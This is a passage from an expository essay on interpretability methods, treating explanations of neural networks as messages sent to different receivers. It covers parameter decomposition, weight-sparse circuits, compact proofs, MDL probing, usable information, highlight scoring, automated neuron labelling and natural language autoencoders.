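C is the number of components, so log₂ C is the number of bits needed to name one. The *rank* measures how complicated a component's matrices are. A matrix of rank one responds to a single direction in its input and produces output along a single direction, and a matrix of rank five is a sum of five of these. In the derivation, α is the number of bits used to record how strongly each rank-one piece affects the output, but in practice the researcher chooses its value. If α is 0, the shortest description has one component, the whole network. If α is very large, every component has rank one.

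The training objective used by Braun and colleagues has three terms, for faithfulness to the weights, the number of components and their simplicity. The first penalises any difference between the sum of the components and the original weights. Training algorithms cannot minimise a count of components or a rank directly, so the other two terms use substitutes. To reduce the number of components, Braun and colleagues run the network with only the few most influential ones and train its output to match the original network's. To make the components simpler, they penalise a smooth quantity that tends to be small when the rank is low.

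The researchers tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One network stores 40 features in 10 dimensions. The components the method found pointed in almost exactly the expected directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 is a perfect match), but were about 6% too small. Another network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and the method found a component for each function. When the neurons were spread over two layers, it still mostly succeeded, but more components mixed two functions.

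The tests show that the method can find short descriptions of this kind, but they are weaker evidence that these are the right descriptions to look for. For the network with 40 features, Braun and colleagues chose the expected answer because it adds up to the original weights, uses few components at a time and consists of simple components. The method optimises the same three properties. It was also slow and very sensitive to its settings.

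Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made the method more practical in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Each component in the original method was as large as the whole network, which took a lot of memory. The new version splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, which researchers can group afterwards. A small additional network predicts how important each subcomponent is for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, the algorithm multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and the output should stay the same. The less important a subcomponent is, the more it may shrink, down to zero when g is 0. This version recovered the expected mechanisms in the same small networks and in two harder ones.

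The random shrinking guards against decompositions that are only lookup tables. Like the one-hot code for SAEs, such a decomposition would have a separate component for every training input, each built to reproduce the right output for that input alone, and it would explain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues require that the unimportant components can be removed in any combination. A lookup table would fail this requirement, because leaving some of the other components switched on would disturb the output.

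### Two receivers in one formula

Bushnaq and colleagues applied a newer version of the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. Rather than relying only on random combinations, this version searches for the combination that damages the output most. Another new term penalises subcomponents that the network needs often. One subcomponent needed on half of the inputs gets a larger penalty than two that are each needed on a quarter, which favours separating unrelated computations. The justification is again in bits. Rounding errors do more damage in a frequently used subcomponent, so the sender must transmit its numbers more precisely.

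On average, the model needed 205 of its 9,972 active subcomponents for each token. Keeping only those subcomponents raised its prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The short description therefore leaves out much of what the model learned.

The length of this description depends on what the receiver already has. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same two quantities as in the formula above to group subcomponents into larger components, and they explain them by imagining two receivers. One receiver gets explanations for a whole dataset and has the full dictionary of components, so the sender only has to name the ones in use. The other gets an explanation for a single token and doesn't have the dictionary, so the sender must transmit the matrices themselves.

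Naming 205 of the ungrouped subcomponents takes about 2,700 bits. Each subcomponent consists of two vectors with a total of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix it comes from. At 8 bits per number, sending the vectors for all 205 takes about 2.5 to 6.3 million bits.

The setting α determines how much each receiver counts, and therefore what the method treats as a single mechanism. Suppose the network needs each of two subcomponents on 1,000 tokens, and needs both on 800 of those. Keeping them separate takes 2,000 messages. Merging them reduces this to 1,200, but each message then contains a component of rank two. The totals below are for a dictionary of 10,000 components.

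| | α = 5 | α = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate components | 36,575 bits | 126,575 bits |
| One merged component | 27,945 bits | 135,945 bits |

Merging them gives the shorter description at α = 5, and keeping them apart does at α = 50. The switch comes at about α = 27, and the network is the same in both columns. Bushnaq and colleagues justify both penalties by what helps people. They assume that longer descriptions of a single computation are harder to understand, and that reusing the same components makes it easier to combine explanations of many inputs. They did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because the individual subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret.

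They also compared their subcomponents with transcoder features. One transcoder feature may affect several layers, while a subcomponent belongs to one matrix, so they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per reconstructed layer, and active parameters. Their method balanced size and accuracy better on all three counts, so the choice of unit here did not change which method did better. The training objective mattered more. When they trained transcoders to reproduce the model's final output, as their own method does, the best transcoders were more accurate for their size.

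However, those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained on the original model's activations as input. When each of these instead received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by about 3, compared with about 0.2 for the best transcoders under their training conditions. The subcomponents raised the loss by only 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition. A researcher who looked only at the number of features and the error under training conditions would have picked the less reliable explanation.

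Repeated runs of the decomposition find parts that match only partly, whereas one might hope for the same parts each time if length were a property of the network alone. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran it from different random starting points, the vectors that make up the best-matching subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions instead of one correct set of mechanisms. They add that a short description of the weights in use is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation, and that nobody yet has a general measure of how simple a computation is.

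### Networks trained to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks to have shorter descriptions, instead of looking for a shorter description of an ordinary network. They forced most of the weights to be zero so that each neuron has few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The models learned to predict Python code.

To measure circuit size, the team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the error below a fixed level, with all other nodes frozen at their average activation. The team then counted the edges (nonzero weights) between those nodes and averaged the counts over the tasks. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense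 model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the complete model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Counting edges leaves out the bits needed to record where they are. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, recording the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11.4 bits, which a dense network does not need. This makes little difference to the comparison. Even if naming an edge took 30 bits in the sparse model and 20 in the dense one, the sparse circuits would still be almost 11 times shorter.

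The choice of unit is a more serious problem for the comparison. The dense model's circuits also consist of neurons and individual channels, but a dense model often spreads one concept over many of these. Its circuits might be much shorter if described in SAE features or parameter components. So the result usefully shows that sparse training makes neurons good units for describing a network, but it doesn't show that dense models lack a short description.

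Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have 41 edges in the complete model, including these 9, so a full account of the circuit does not cover everything they do.

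Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that in a long list the signal would be too weak for the model to close a nested list correctly. The model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is better evidence of understanding than a low edge count.

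*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses the single weight as the unit of explanation. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models are interpretable on their own, far more than in dense models. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. In a model with one nonzero weight in a thousand, this alone makes 99.9% of the parameters interpretable, so the informative figure is the one for nonzero weights.

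Sparser models are less capable for a given size, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best dense models. They have therefore begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, using small networks called bridges to translate between the activations of the two. The results are preliminary. If the bridges work, a receiver could study the sparse model to learn about the dense one, but would need the bridges as further shared background.

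### A proof checker as the receiver

All these methods require the researcher to make assumptions about what the receiver knows. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use a proof-checking program as the receiver, which they can specify completely. As *Evaluating Explanations* describes the method, the program takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network on a given distribution of inputs. A good explanation lets the program guarantee high accuracy with little computation. The length of the proof therefore means the amount of computation needed to check it, not the number of bits in a message.

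Counting bits would not work here, because the checker already has the weights. It could run the network on every input and find the exact accuracy without any explanation. The explanation saves computing time, which Kolmogorov complexity ignores.

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on very small networks that receive a list of K numbers and are meant to output the largest. If the lists contain four numbers between 0 and 63, checking every list takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs of the network. The shortest proof requires no runs but guarantees only that the accuracy is at least zero, and useful proofs lie between these two extremes.

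In a simplified example, the explanation is that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The checker can then compare how much attention the network pays to each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of numbers and calculate how the worst case would affect the output. This takes far less work than running every list. But the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy, because the worst cases for different steps may never occur together.

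The checker compares each statement in the explanation with the weights, so a false explanation leads to a weaker guarantee, but the guarantee still holds. Gross and colleagues could therefore use the guarantee to grade faithfulness. Among proofs that take similar compute to check, a stronger guarantee indicates a more faithful explanation. They also found preliminary evidence that understanding a network better makes the proofs shorter.

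The main obstacle was "structureless errors". An explanation rarely accounts for a weight matrix completely, and the remainder has no pattern that a proof could use. The checker must therefore assume that the remainder causes the largest possible error. If ten such remainders can each shift the output by 1 in either direction, a proof has to allow for a shift of 10, even though the typical shift would be only about 3 if their signs were independent.

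Bushnaq and colleagues have a similar problem when they search for the most harmful combination of components to remove. A large network contains many unused mechanisms whose small effects normally cancel out, but the search can remove only those that push in one direction, so the rest add up. An explanation that must withstand every such search has to include mechanisms that hardly matter in practice. They therefore limit the search to combinations that do damage on many inputs at once. Gross and colleagues similarly suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. Either change would make explanations shorter, but the receiver would no longer have a proof.

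A proof that is short for the checker may still be useless to a person. A computer makes 4,096 comparisons in an instant, but a person would lose track long before the end and would still have to work out that the comparisons are about finding the largest number. Gross and colleagues report that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. They also could not shorten by much the part of the proof about what the network writes to its output once it has attended to a number, although a person needs only a few words to say that the network copies the number.

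## Second view: the receiver is a learner new to the task

Researchers who work with probes usually think of the receiver as a learning algorithm that has never seen the task and must learn it from examples. A proof checker, by contrast, follows fixed rules and never learns. The researchers test short explanations, such as "this layer encodes whether a word is a noun or a verb". It is hard to tell whether the layer really encodes the property or the probe has learned it unaided.

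### Why accuracy was not enough

Researchers at first judged what a layer encoded mainly by the accuracy of its probe. If a probe could identify the part of speech of 97% of words from the layer's activations (called *representations* in this literature), they concluded that the layer encoded parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019) objected in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any labelling, as long as the representation loses no information about the input.

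They demonstrated this with *control tasks*. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, choosing each tag about as often as it occurs in real text, and used that tag wherever the word appeared. If "dog" was assigned the tag for a past-tense verb, it was labelled a past-tense verb in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag.

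The representations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model. Its layer 0 represents each word without context, and layers 1 and 2 take the rest of the sentence into account. On layer 1, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons labelled 97.3% of words correctly with the real tags and 92.8% with the random ones. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the numbers in the representation, reached 97.2% with the real tags and 71.2% with the random ones. The two probes would seem equally informative if judged only by their accuracy on the real tags.

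Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*, and recommend probes with high selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably increase it. The drawback is that someone has to search for good settings by hand.

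### Alice, Bob and the labels

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replaced accuracy with the length of a message. Alice has a set of representations and the correct label for each. Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels follow from the representations by a simple rule, the message is short.

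If Alice and Bob ignore the representations and treat all K labels as equally likely, each label takes log₂ K bits. The ELMo experiment used 950,028 words and 45 tags, so the labels take 5.49 bits per word, or about 5.2 million bits in total. A trained probe gives a shorter code because it assigns a high probability to most of the correct labels. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the message has to convey it as well. Voita and Titov do this in two ways.

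The *variational code* is a two-part code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels. The probe in the main experiment has about two million weights. At 8 bits each they would take over 16 million bits, three times as many as the uncompressed labels, so Alice sends each weight only as precisely as the labels require:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[ Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a representation, yᵢ its label and θ the probe's weights. The prior α is the distribution of weights that Bob expects. Alice chooses a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights whose exact value matters and broad for the others. E is the average over weights drawn from β. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far β departs from α. A weight that keeps its prior distribution adds nothing to this term. Voita and Titov use a prior that favours zeros, so training removes neurons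 that save fewer bits in encoding the labels than they take to describe.

The *online code* sends no weights. Alice divides the labels into blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, and sends the first block at log₂ K bits per label. She and Bob then train the same probe on that block, which gives both of them the same weights θ₁, and use it to encode the second block. After each block they train again on everything sent so far:

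L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels of block i + 1 | their representations)

with the sum running from i = 1 to S − 1.

Suppose that 800 words are half nouns and half verbs, and that the blocks end at 100, 200, 400 and 800. With one representation, the probe learns the rule from the first 100 words and afterwards gives every correct label a probability of 0.99, so each label takes 0.0145 bits. The message takes about 110 bits. With another representation, the probe can only guess until it has seen 400 words, and the message takes about 406 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, and the messages differ in length only because the second probe needed more examples.

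### What Bob must already have

Neither code works unless Alice and Bob have agreed on a good deal beforehand.

| | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|
| Shared background | representations, set of labels, model class of the probe, prior over its weights | representations, set of labels, model class of the probe, random seed, learning algorithm, block schedule |
| Message | weights, then labels | labels only |

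The representations are the largest uncounted item. Each has 1,024 numbers in ELMo, so Bob starts with nearly a billion numbers. The block schedule matters less. Voita and Titov end the first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly double the endpoint each time, until the last probe trains on half of the data and encodes the other half. The first block takes about 5,200 bits whatever the representation.

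Bob knows no English, and for him the tags could just as well be the numbers from 1 to 45. But the probe's form and learning algorithm determine which patterns he finds after a few examples and which he finds late or never.

### The ELMo experiment

Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's tasks and data, with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. Each cell below gives the result for the real tags, then for the control tags, with lengths in kilobits.

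| | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 1 the two accuracies are less than six points apart, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits as the real ones. The real tags take about 0.1 bits per word, down from 5.49. On layer 0 the probe is more accurate with the random tags, and only the code lengths put the two tasks in the right order. With the variational code, training on layer 1 cut the probe for real tags to about 40,000 connections, while the probe for random tags kept about 307,000.

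Code length and selectivity sometimes rank layers differently. With linear probes, Hewitt and Liang found layer 2 more selective than layer 1 (31.4 points against 26.0), and asked which of the two represents parts of speech better. Both codes are shorter for layer 1. The rankings differ because a layer's selectivity is higher when random tags are harder to learn from it, as they are when the word's identity is harder to recover, whereas Voita and Titov rank the layers by the real tags alone.

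A second set of experiments compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above layer 0. Probes on the random copy do surprisingly well, with 95.7% accuracy for parts of speech on layer 1 against 97.8% for the trained model. The online code separates the two more clearly, at 294 kilobits for the random copy and 192 for the trained model. Voita and Titov report that the variational and online codes agree, which is true for the large differences but not for some of the small ones. For coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), layer 2 of the trained model has a longer variational code than the random copy, 56.8 kilobits to 54.3, but a shorter online code, 55 to 65.

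They also claim that code length, unlike accuracy, is stable across probe settings, and they tested ten. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten settings, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The online code for the real tags on layer 1 stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits, and the ranking of the three layers by code length never changed. Changing the random seed could reverse the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy but not by code length.

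This is good evidence that a researcher need not tune the probe, but the ten receivers are similar. All are networks with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 neurons, trained from scratch with no earlier training on language. None is a linear probe, the kind that Hewitt and Liang found most selective. Even among these similar networks, the lengths for the random tags on layer 1 range from 477 to 790 kilobits, because the narrower networks are worse at memorising. The experiment therefore shows that the ranking holds across novice networks of different sizes, which is a much weaker claim than that it holds across different kinds of receiver.

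### How much a limited receiver can use

Shannon's information theory ignores such differences between receivers. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an army that intercepts encrypted messages. An analyst who can't decrypt the messages learns nothing from them, but by Shannon's measure they contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them.

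Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of prediction rules that the receiver is able to use. Let H_V(Y) be the average number of bits per label Y under the best rule in V that ignores the input X, and H_V(Y | X) the number under the best rule that may use it. Then the *V-information* is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear rules with a fixed Gaussian error, it is proportional to R², the share of variance a linear regression explains. Decrypting the messages raises their V-information for the analyst, although processing can never raise Shannon information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls V-information an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026)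 uses it to compare representations, and notes that usable information depends on the learner's built-in preferences and expressive power as well as on the representation.

V-information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that the receiver can always ignore the input. They also assume that the receiver has found the best rule in V, however many examples that takes. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) drop this assumption in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* to resolve a puzzle in Pimentel's earlier work. That work had concluded that BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, encodes the same information about a task as the original sentence. The conclusion is correct with unlimited data and the right probe, but it leaves no reason to probe BERT.

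Their receiver is a Bayesian agent with a prior over prediction rules, which it updates on a dataset d_N of N labelled examples. For a representation R and a label T, the *Bayesian mutual information* is

I(R → T | d_N) = H(T | d_N) − H(T | R, d_N)

The first term is the average number of bits needed to encode a new label if the agent doesn't look at the representation, and the second is the average if it does. Both averages use the true frequencies of the labels, so mistaken beliefs make the terms larger. As N grows, the measure approaches V-information, where V contains every rule the agent's prior allows. If V includes the true rule, the measure approaches Shannon's mutual information.

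The measure can be negative, as Pimentel and Cotterell show with an agent that has a wrong prior. In the simplest version, two fair coins are independent, but the agent believes they match with probability 2/3. Without seeing the first coin, it needs 1 bit for the second. After seeing the first, it needs log₂(3/2) = 0.585 bits when the coins match and log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits when they do not. Each happens half the time, so the agent needs 1.085 bits on average, 0.085 more than if it had not seen the first coin. By its own beliefs it has gained 0.082 bits, so a receiver cannot judge how informative an explanation is by how much more certain it feels.

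Pimentel and Cotterell found something similar with real representations. They trained probes on datasets ranging from a single example to a complete corpus, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. When the task was to name the grammatical relation between two English words and examples were scarce, BERT and two related models gave negative information, meaning that a probe using them predicted new labels worse than one that only counted how often each label occurs. The older fastText vectors, which do not depend on context, did not have this problem. Pimentel and Cotterell explain that BERT's representations have many dimensions, so a learner with a weak prior easily finds patterns in them that are not there.

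The method may exaggerate the effect because Pimentel and Cotterell use the single most probable network, which is likely to be more overconfident than a full Bayesian agent that averages over all the networks compatible with the data. Still, ordinary probes are also single networks, so the warning applies to them.

The online code is closely related to this measure, but it adds up the bits that the agent needs at every stage of learning, whereas Bayesian mutual information compares one stage with a baseline. The sum keeps growing as long as labels remain uncertain, and the ranking of two representations can depend on the size of the dataset. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) tries to remove this growth with *surplus description length*, which subtracts the bits that even the true distribution would need. Pimentel and Cotterell argue that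 the surplus also grows without limit if the probe's weights are continuous, since a learner can always determine them a little more precisely. A second version in the 2020 paper counts only the bits above a target loss, which the researcher has to choose, so counting can stop once the learner reaches that target.

### The case for a novice, and against

The best reason to choose a novice is that it has no prior knowledge of the task. If Bob were a linguist or a large language model, a short message might reflect what Bob already knew about grammar and tell us little about ELMo. A novice has only the representations, the examples and the general inductive biases of a learning algorithm. Pimentel and Cotterell build this into their definition by using priors under which the representation makes no difference until the learner sees the first example.

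*Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows that results are much harder to interpret when the receiver is experienced. It used a pretrained language model as the probe, which labelled 74.48% of words correctly with random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy with real ones. Judged by selectivity, which is the gap between those two accuracies, it would be the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on a control task comes from the probe alone, because if it did, the probe should succeed with any representation.

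The objection is that no actual user is this much of a novice. A linguist who wonders whether layer 1 encodes nouns already knows what a noun is. Given the sentences, she could tag them herself, and Alice would have nothing to send. She wants to know how the layer stores the tags and what the network does with them, and she can't learn either from 96 kilobits of labels for a probe. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) makes the point about what the network does, noting that a probe finds a correlation and cannot establish that the property has any causal role in the network. Bob is also far better than the linguist at finding patterns, because he can search a billion numbers for them.

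The objection is not serious when the goal is to rank layers or models on one task, because the novice then serves as a common standard and need not resemble the person using it. The objection has more force when a short code is supposed to show that an explanation is simple for somebody.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* also uses Alice and Bob, but both start with the same pretrained language model, so Bob is not a novice. Alice sends him the labels for further training. The *excess description length* is the length of the online code minus the number of bits the finished model would need to encode the same number of new labels. In the 800-word example, it is about 99 bits for the first representation and 394 for the second. If the labels are coin tosses, it is zero on average, because the finished model predicts new tosses no better than the pretrained model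 did.

The aim is to tell whether training teaches a model something new or draws out an ability it already had. In the paper's example, "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" may all be correct answers to "What is 2 + 2?" A model that can already produce each of them may need only one example to find out which kind is wanted, while a novice would have to learn arithmetic first. The paper also proves that the excess depends on the training algorithm, and calls this "not a defect but a feature" because algorithms differ in how efficiently they learn from the same data.

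### MDL probes in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work still assumes a novice receiver and uses the online code. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) measures how well models of word formation encode the phonological features of speech sounds. It divides the length of the uniform code by the length of the online code to compare languages with different sets of sounds, and warns that this score is strictly relative.

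Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, probed BERT and similar models for the gender of the people described in a set of 396,347 short biographies. As a baseline they used the same architectures with random weights, which shows how much of the compression Bob could achieve without any training of the model. In each model, information about gender first became harder to extract from layer to layer, and near the end even the random network allowed better compression. It then rose to its highest level in the last layer. Methods that are meant to remove gender bias often had little effect on the representations and sometimes made gender easier to extract, even where the model's outputs became less biased. (The formula they print for compression is the inverse of the usual one, but their discussion treats higher values as better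 compression.)

In the 2026 study of Chronos, a time-series model, Bob keeps updating one probe on a mixture of new and old samples instead of retraining on all the earlier data after each block. The study also sets a stricter standard for control tasks, whose labels should take about as many bits as the uniform code or more. The ELMo probes would fail this test, since they compressed the random tags about tenfold on layer 1. Each word's tag is chosen at random but stays the same at every occurrence, so Bob can predict it for any word he has seen before.

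### Scoring highlighted words

Researchers also use the online code to grade explanations meant for people. A *highlight explanation* scores every word in a model's input by its influence on the answer, and an interface can then mark the highest-scoring words. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) tests whether highlights reveal where an answer came from. In one example, a language model has learned that the football club Newport County is based in Newport, and then receives a passage that places it in Ankara. The model may answer from memory or from the passage, and the highlights should show which.

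Bob is a small two-layer network. For each question, it receives the five highest importance scores from the passage and predicts whether the model used the passage or its memory. Bob first trains on 10% of the cases and then updates after every ten. Sun and colleagues average the results over ten random orders of the data. A good highlighting method gives a short code for the source of the answers.

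Sun and colleagues compared four methods on five language models and four datasets. With a single contradictory passage, the best method was one that removes each word in turn and records how much the answer changes. It typically reduced Bob's uncertainty by 19.8%. MechLight, their own method, displays the attention of the single attention head that contributed most to the answer, and reduced the uncertainty by 16.5%. Two widely used methods, based on gradients and on attention in the last layer, reduced it by about 9%. When there were two passages and Bob had to tell which one the model had used, MechLight did best, with a reduction of 24.9%. These percentages come from a separate estimate of mutual information, but the code lengths showed the same trends.

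The way MechLight selects the attention head may have improved its result. It selects the head after the model has answered, by one criterion if the answer came from the passage and by another if it came from memory. Bob may therefore be detecting which kind of head MechLight selected, which would shorten the code even if the highlighted words were useless.

A more basic problem is that Bob sees only five numbers and not the words, so a score of 0.4 on "Ankara" looks the same to him as a score of 0.4 on "the". A person would understand the first highlight immediately and learn nothing from the second. When Sun and colleagues examined cases in which the highlights missed the answer, they often found highlights of the second kind, on punctuation and words such as "the". In her doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) reserves the term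 "utility" for whether an explanation helps a user achieve a goal, which Bob's code length cannot establish. Sun and colleagues leave studies with people to future work. They draw on research about people only in setting the limit of five highlights, which they chose because people tend to attend to only a few causes of an event.

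## Third view: the receiver is another model

A learner trained from scratch processes highlighted words only as numbers, but a language model can use their meaning. Given an English sentence about a neuron, a language model acting as a *simulator* can predict where the neuron will fire, and a researcher can compare the prediction with the real activations. Since 2023, researchers have used models as receivers to grade explanations, and more recently to train the models that write them.

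### Labels and simulators

In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write and test explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each neuron, they searched 50,000 passages for the 20 on which it fired most strongly, and GPT-4 wrote a short label for what those passages had in common. A separate copy of GPT-4, the simulator, was given only the label and some new text, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

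A label can predict when a neuron fires without capturing what the neuron does to the model's output. Bills and colleagues therefore also replaced the real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2's predictions changed:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron fixed at its average)

If fixing the neuron at its average changes the predictions by 0.10 and using the simulated activations changes them by 0.04, the score is 0.6. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that Bills and colleagues found correlation a reasonable substitute.

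GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons. Most of the labels scored poorly, and just over 1,000, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI noted that a neuron may respond to many unrelated things, or to a single concept that people have no word for. In either case, no short English label would fit, however good the explainer was.

Bills and colleagues also tried changing what was explained. They started with a random direction in the activations of layer 10, had GPT-4 label it, and then adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's predictions better. After several rounds the directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. The procedure searches the network for directions whose activations this receiver can predict from a short label.

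### Cheaper scores and no labels at all

SAEs can have millions of features, and simulating each one token by token is slow. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI proposed treating a label as a classifier that separates passages where the feature fires from passages where it doesn't. If a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word *stop*" is too broad, and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. Simulation tends to favour the broad label, because researchers test labels mostly on passages where the feature fires.

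Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) compared several such scores in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted 700 passages, on a scale from 1 to 4. The costs below are for scoring 100,000 features. Llama 70b is the receiver for every score except embedding, which uses a much smaller model.

| Score | What the receiver does with the label | Cost | Correlation with human ratings |
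|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predicts the activation on each token | $3,600 or more | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | judges whether the right tokens are marked | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | picks out the passages where the feature fires | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | predicts the text of the passage | not stated | 0.34 |
| Embedding | compares the label with the passage as vectors | about $50 | 0.32 |

Surprisal is the closest of these to description length. For a passage x, a label z and a fixed dummy label z̃, it uses the quantity

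bits saved = log₂ p(x | z) − log₂ p(x | z̃)

If a passage has a probability of one in a million under the dummy label and one in a thousand under the real one, the label saves about 10 bits. A good label should save more bits on passages where the feature fires than on others. Yet this score matches human judgments only about half as well as fuzzing does. This may be because the code covers every word in the passage, while the feature can fire on only one of them. Paulo and colleagues think they could improve the set-up.

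None of these scores accounts for label length. Paulo and colleagues believe that shorter labels are generally more useful and planned to include length in later scores. They also found that a smaller scoring model gives lower scores. The score therefore depends on both the label and the receiver, although in EleutherAI's earlier tests, scores from models of different sizes rose and fell together.

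A low score can mean that the feature has no clear meaning, that the explainer wrote a bad label, or that the scoring model misread a good one. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) therefore adapts the scores so that they don't require a label. This tests the features more directly, but it removes the message whose length one might want to measure.

Later work returned to written explanations and trained models to produce them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a feature's activations as feedback to improve its labels. The model in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) writes a label from a feature's direction, without using any passages where the feature fires. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) drop the dictionary of features.

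### How an NLA works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic start with three copies of the same language model. One copy, the target, stays unchanged and supplies the activations. For the Claude models in their main tests, these come from a layer two-thirds of the way through the network.

Another copy becomes the verbalizer. It receives a fixed prompt containing a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. The researchers replace the placeholder's usual numbers with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes its description one token at a time.

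The last copy becomes the reconstructor. It keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, and it reads the description inside another fixed prompt. The researchers take its activation at the final token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that this is the state of a model that has just read a description, not yet the state the researchers want to reconstruct. A learned linear map with an added constant converts the first state into the second.

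Exact copies of the target can't do these jobs straight away. The verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation as input, so at first it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both models a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and record the target's activation at the last token. They then ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe, in at most 150 to 200 words, the four or five features of the text so far that a language model would most likely use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude sees only the text, so the summaries are educated guesses about what the activation contains.

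After the warm start, the two models train together to minimise the average reconstruction error

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer cannot, because its output consists of separate words and the error gives no direct signal about how to change them. It learns by reinforcement learning instead. In the open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, receives a higher reward for those with a smaller error, and becomes more likely to write similar ones.

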